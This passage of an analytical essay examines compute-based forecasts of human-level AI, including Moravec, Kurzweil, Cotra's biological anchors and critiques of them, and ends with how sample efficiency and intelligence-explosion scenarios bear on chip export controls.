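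In practice, the first run would take longer than 20 minutes. With a million tokens per batch, it would update the weights only 200 times, which is probably too few to learn much. Smaller batches would allow more updates but leave many chips idle. Gwern's method would have the same problem, since it depends on a long series of updates that can't happen in parallel.

The first run would be constrained more by memory than by arithmetic, but the memory needed isn't prohibitive. At 16 bits each, 10^14 parameters take 200 terabytes. Training usually also requires storing a more precise copy of every weight, its latest gradient and two running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 petabytes. That would fill about 8,500 chips with 190 gigabytes each. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than ten times as many chips. A sparse network would need less computation but the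 same amount of memory, and Gwern suspects that sparsity would weaken the effect he is hoping for.

The third run isn't feasible for now, partly because of its cost and partly because it would take over 50 times as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

The first two runs are affordable, but no known method would make either of them work as well as a person. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the first would predict text about as well as a compute-optimal model with 55 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. Kim's methods would help a little. A developer could divide the 10^14 parameters among 70,000 models of 1.4 billion each and train every model on the 200 million tokens 16 times, for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. By the team's extrapolation, the combined models would do no better than one trained the ordinary way on a billion tokens. OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 on roughly ten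 times that much text, and it still does worse on the "herself" test than six-year-olds did on theirs.

The second run has 500 times as much data. If all of it were text, the law predicts that the network would perform slightly worse than GPT-3, despite using about 200 times as much training compute. Most of a person's sensory data is pictures and sound, so the network would probably be even worse at language.

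## Forecasts of AI built on the brain comparison

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when AI will match people. They reason that the brain shows how much computation is enough for human intelligence, and that computation gets cheaper at a fairly steady rate. They extend that trend to find the year when a brain's worth of computation becomes affordable, and expect human-level AI at about that time. This last step is the weakest because the right software may come much later.

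### Dates based on the price of hardware

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that rate by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030. Both happened early, with Japan's Earth Simulator passing it in 2002 and a $700 graphics card in 2017. By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate to 10^14. He then expected cheap machines to reach that rate in the 2020s, and robots to be as intelligent as people by about 2040. He was about right on the hardware, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale for $1,600 in 2022, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

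Kurzweil used a much higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 1999 he expected a personal computer to match it by about 2020, and a machine to pass the Turing test, by being taken for a human in conversation, by 2029. Hardware has fallen behind his forecast. In 2020 a $10,000 V100 chip ran at a 200th of Kurzweil's figure, and each of the data-centre chips that trained GPT-6 Astra runs at about an eighth of it.

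Language models passed as human in conversation earlier than forecast, at least in short tests. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model, then say which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on whether a machine can pass as human requires two-hour interviews, which would be much harder to pass.

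These forecasts covered the computation needed to run a human-level system but not to train one. An RTX 4090 can run a small language model but would take 380,000 years to do the arithmetic used to train GPT-6 Astra.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast centred on when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That depends on how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and on how quickly cheaper chips, better methods and bigger budgets would make the training affordable.

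Nobody can measure the compute requirement directly, so Cotra estimated it from six biological anchors. Each anchor produced a wide range of possible values, and the table shows the medians. Each weight is the probability she assigned to that anchor being roughly right.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% | 10 times |
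| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 10,000 times |
| Genome | A model with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 million times |
| Neural network, medium tasks | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 30 million times |
| Neural network, long tasks | A brain-sized model that gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% | 100 billion times |
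| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 100 trillion times |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. The last column overstates the remaining gap, because methods have improved since 2020.

The unadjusted lifetime total was 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it about 1,000-fold, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, because models were clearly learning less efficiently than people. For example, a person would take about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. Babies also start with innate priors that a model might have to learn. A less efficient design would require a larger model, which needs more computation for each second of experience and also more experience.

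That gave 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, reasoning that someone would have built a transformative model if so little compute were enough. She ruled out amounts below 10^23 FLOP, her estimate for AlphaStar, and assigned less probability to amounts up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28. She was right not to use the unadjusted total, since PaLM passed it in 2022 and was not transformative.

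The neural network anchors assume a model that uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain, to allow for engineers' designs being worse than evolution's. Judging by the networks of the time, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

The three versions differ in what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, that is about one word. For learning to run a company, it could be years. Her formula is:

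training compute = FLOP per second of experience × horizon in seconds × number of data points

number of data points = 1,700 × parameters^0.8

One of Cotra's examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per second of experience and a horizon of one hour:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

With a horizon of one second, the same model would need only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years, a billionfold range, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

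She took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Ordinary training produced much less efficient learners, so developers might have to train a model specifically to learn well. Evolution had selected good learners by how they fared over whole lifetimes, and judging a model the same way could take months or years of experience per data point.

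Shorter horizons could be enough if people reward sensible steps immediately, if long tasks break into short ones, or if skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones. Good evidence now supports the last possibility. Today's models learn mostly by predicting the next token, then practice on longer tasks, and by late 2026 the leading ones often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they still don't learn as efficiently as people, which was Cotra's main reason for considering long horizons.

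The genome anchor also assumes a horizon of years, but with only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon design such a model, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per second instead of the usual few.

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected how much compute developers could afford. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's GDP. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

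### Whether the anchors constrain the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked this approach in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that machines need not use resources as brains do, so how much computation an AI system will need depends on what its designers know, not on how much a brain or evolution used. For example, a brain runs on 20 watts, and desktop computers already used more than that in the 1980s, but that didn't help anyone predict when AI would arrive.

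Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones, so the true date was probably earlier.

A defender of the anchors can accept that machines and brains work differently, because the method requires only that engineers' products aren't better or worse than nature's by an enormous, unpredictable factor. Paul Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with natural counterparts for Cotra's project, and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. This gives some support to using nature as a rough guide, but the comparison covered few cases, and the answer depends on which quantity is compared. In the replies to Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's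 past AI beliefs* (2025), even a defender of the anchors called the evidence for this assumption small and fragile, but still considered the method better than any other they knew of.

Another defence is that the anchors limit how late AI is likely to arrive without predicting the year. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, described the method as asking when someone could afford to train a brain-sized model by crude trial and error. At the time, training one on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars. If that eventually became affordable and worked, any cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky therefore thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early.

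Most of Yudkowsky's point still stands under this defence, because AI could arrive at any time before the latest date. That date is also uncertain, because it assumes that ordinary training will produce the necessary abilities if it is large enough, and that developers can find suitable tasks and data. Cotra gave a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough.

People also used the forecast as more than a limit. Karnofsky's best guesses were similar to Cotra's dates. In the 2025 post, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of basing its funding on a 30-year median. A commenter who had known the foundation at the time agreed that its median was about 30 years, but doubted that this had much effect on its grants for technical research.

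### Why the median now looks too late

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median forecast to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and he attributed the error mainly to one input. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Alexander uses a later estimate of 200%, which means efficiency triples each year.

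Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other main inputs. Her main source compared image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a broad range of abilities would be harder than progress on one test. Alexander points to later research suggesting that efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks, because they leave more room for improvement. The 16-month trend was already too slow, and Cotra's adjustment made the error worse.

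In 2023 Tom Davidson published a related model that also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Its median forecast was 2043. John Crox later put measured growth rates into the model, which moved the date to 2030.

Alexander says Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but this overstates the accuracy of Cotra's forecast for later years. Her assumptions about price and spending imply that the largest training runs would grow about 1.9-fold a year after 2025, following faster growth before then. OpenAI's runs grew about 3.6-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. The largest error in the forecast concerned improvements in methods, but it was also wrong about the size of training runs.

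Even the threefold figure for better methods is very uncertain. A later analysis by Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Each rate, if it had held for six years, would give a different answer to how much compute GPT-6 Astra's training would have taken with the methods of 2020:

| Yearly gain from better methods | GPT-6 Astra's training in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Compared with Cotra's anchors |
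|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 5 × 10^27 | Half the lifetime anchor |
| 2-fold (Epoch AI, low end) | 6 × 10^28 | 6 times the lifetime anchor |
| 3-fold (Alexander) | 7 × 10^29 | A 14th of the short-task anchor |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10^33 | 100 times the short-task anchor |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI, high end) | 1.6 × 10^37 | 500 times the medium-task anchor |

Critics of the anchors argue that Cotra's compute requirement was itself wrong, and that the other inputs weren't the main problem. Averaging several estimates reduces random errors if they all measure the same thing, but Cotra's anchors rest on incompatible assumptions and their medians span 13 orders of magnitude. An average that includes the computation done by the nervous systems of ancient worms may be unrelated to the amount engineers need. Alexander replies that the extremes cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized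 model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. The forecast therefore depends mainly on that one anchor, and his reply doesn't establish that it is right.

Alexander also treats the short-task anchor as refuted, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and haven't transformed the economy. This confuses the length of a task with the effective horizon length. Cotra's short-task anchor is about how quickly training provides feedback, and the finished model may do much longer tasks. Models that learn largely from single tokens and then work for a day are therefore evidence for that anchor.

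The critics have a stronger case on reasoning models, which improved partly by spending more computation on each answer. Cotra's forecast had no input for that computation. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at most tasks, although Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude, while some critics see reasoning models as the kind of change in approach that Yudkowsky expected.

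Even the arrival of transformative AI might not settle who is right about the compute requirement, because the answer also depends on how quickly training methods improved. Suppose it arrives in 2028, after a training run of 10^28 FLOP. If better methods had cut the compute needed threefold each year, the same result would have taken about 7 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods, and Cotra's medium-task anchor would have been about 450 times too high. If they had cut it tenfold each year, the result would have taken 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, and the anchor would have been about 30 times too low.

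The two quantities may not be separable. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language network. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be over 20,000 times as efficient. If many improvements work this way, a single yearly rate can't describe them, because some of the gain appears only when developers build larger models. Epoch AI also thinks much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from better training data.

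### Whether one gaming card could be enough

Forecasts of future compute requirements now differ even more than Cotra's main anchors did. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that roughly one gaming graphics card will be enough both to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. This depends on a brain-like learning algorithm that he expects someone to discover. Training would take about a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022.

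Those two statements fit together. PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and a thousandth of that would keep an RTX 4090 busy for about a year. Whether a brain gets by with so little is less clear:

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Time for an RTX 4090 to match a brain's total by age 18 |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 years |
| 10^14 | 22 years |
| 10^15 | 220 years |
| 10^17 | 22,000 years |

These times assume that the card always runs at its peak. Less precise arithmetic could make the card several times faster, but Byrnes's guess can still be right only if the brain is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range or the new algorithm learns with much less computation than a brain.

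An RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, or about 2 × 10^11 bits. That would hold everything a person learns if the total is around 10^11 bits, but storing 10^14 synapses at 4 bits each would take 50 terabytes. For the card to hold the equivalent of a brain, most of the brain's synapses would have to be redundant, or at least unnecessary in a computer.

Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out almost random, yet lets people learn farming, physics and business, none of which evolution prepared them for. The cortex's design must be compact enough to fit in the genome, but that isn't good evidence that it needs little computation, since a few lines of code can describe a calculation that takes a supercomputer a year.

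Byrnes argues that even such a valuable algorithm could remain undiscovered, because simple ideas can take a long time to find, and compares the search to the one for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, which makes it more believable that AI will find the missing algorithm, if there is one. The proof also counts against Byrnes's view that language models will be no more important in the search than earlier research tools.

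The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reaches the opposite conclusion about hardware, arguing that training a human-level AI will probably take at least 1,000 times the compute of the best gaming card. Most known ways to learn from less data, including bigger networks and EfficientZero V2's simulated practice, use more computation, and the real world is far more complicated than an Atari game.

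That argument depends on known methods, so it can't rule out an algorithm that saves both data and computation. The essay gives a modest example of such a saving. Byrnes says he bases his forecast mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, not on how little data it needs. A good measurement of what neurons compute would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than another comparison of how much text people and models learn from.

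The answer matters for proposals to govern AI by restricting sales of advanced chips or requiring data centres to report large training runs. These measures work best if dangerous systems need tens of thousands of chips, which few companies can buy. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superhuman AI once they knew how. He thinks tracking large data centres would help only slightly.

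*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that controls on training would probably remain useful, but its lower limit on the computation required is too low to guarantee that. A thousand RTX 4090s would have cost $1.6 million at the original price, which many universities could afford, and in a year they could do about as much computation as PaLM's training took. Controls would remain effective only if the requirement is far above that limit, as it is for today's models such as GPT-6 Astra, which took about 400 times as much. The essay expresses less confidence in controls on the use of finished models, since a model trained in a data centre might later run on a single card.

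### Whether automation has to wait for better learners

Poor sample efficiency may not prevent AI from doing most jobs. Patel points out that a company can spread the cost of training over many copies of a model. Suppose that teaching a model one kind of office work costs $1 billion, and that its copies then do the work a million people do in a year. The training costs $1,000 per worker replaced, even if it took thousands of times as much data as a person would need. For a job that only 20 people do, the same training would cost $50 million per worker.

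So human workers would keep an advantage in rare jobs, and in work that changes faster than a company can collect data and retrain a model. Many ordinary jobs include some work of this kind, such as learning a new client's habits. A model can often handle it by reading notes in its prompt, so the advantage may be smaller than the difference in training data suggests.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that even this advantage may not last. Its scenario starts when a company's AI systems can do as much AI research as all its human researchers. They would then improve AI software faster and faster, and eventually discover a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. A few months of data might then be enough to learn most jobs. Forethought expects an algorithm developed on computer tasks to work on other kinds of tasks, because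 learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

The early part of that scenario depends on AI that still learns inefficiently. Models learn today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. A method they invent themselves would have no such material, so they may be worse at using their own discoveries than at using ours. They would also have to create training data better than anything human experts can supply. Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it, since AI could write its own examples and spend longer on each one. That is plausible for programming, where a computer can test the result. Research judgement is harder to test, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data about it could delay the start of the process.

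Chip controls would have different effects in these two cases. If models remain inefficient learners but automate work anyway, as Patel thinks possible, the largest training runs will still need huge data centres. Running the models would also take many chips. A million copies of a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, each producing 100 tokens per second, would need 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than twice the estimated speed of the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra. Controls could therefore limit how much work AI does as well as who trains it.

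In Forethought's scenario, the critical research happens inside a data centre, so controls could affect who succeeds first. They would become less useful if the research produced an algorithm that others could copy and run on a few chips, as Byrnes expects. But Forethought also notes that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast without growth in training compute, which could prevent any acceleration. The supply of chips would then still limit how fast AI improved, even after AI had taken over the research.
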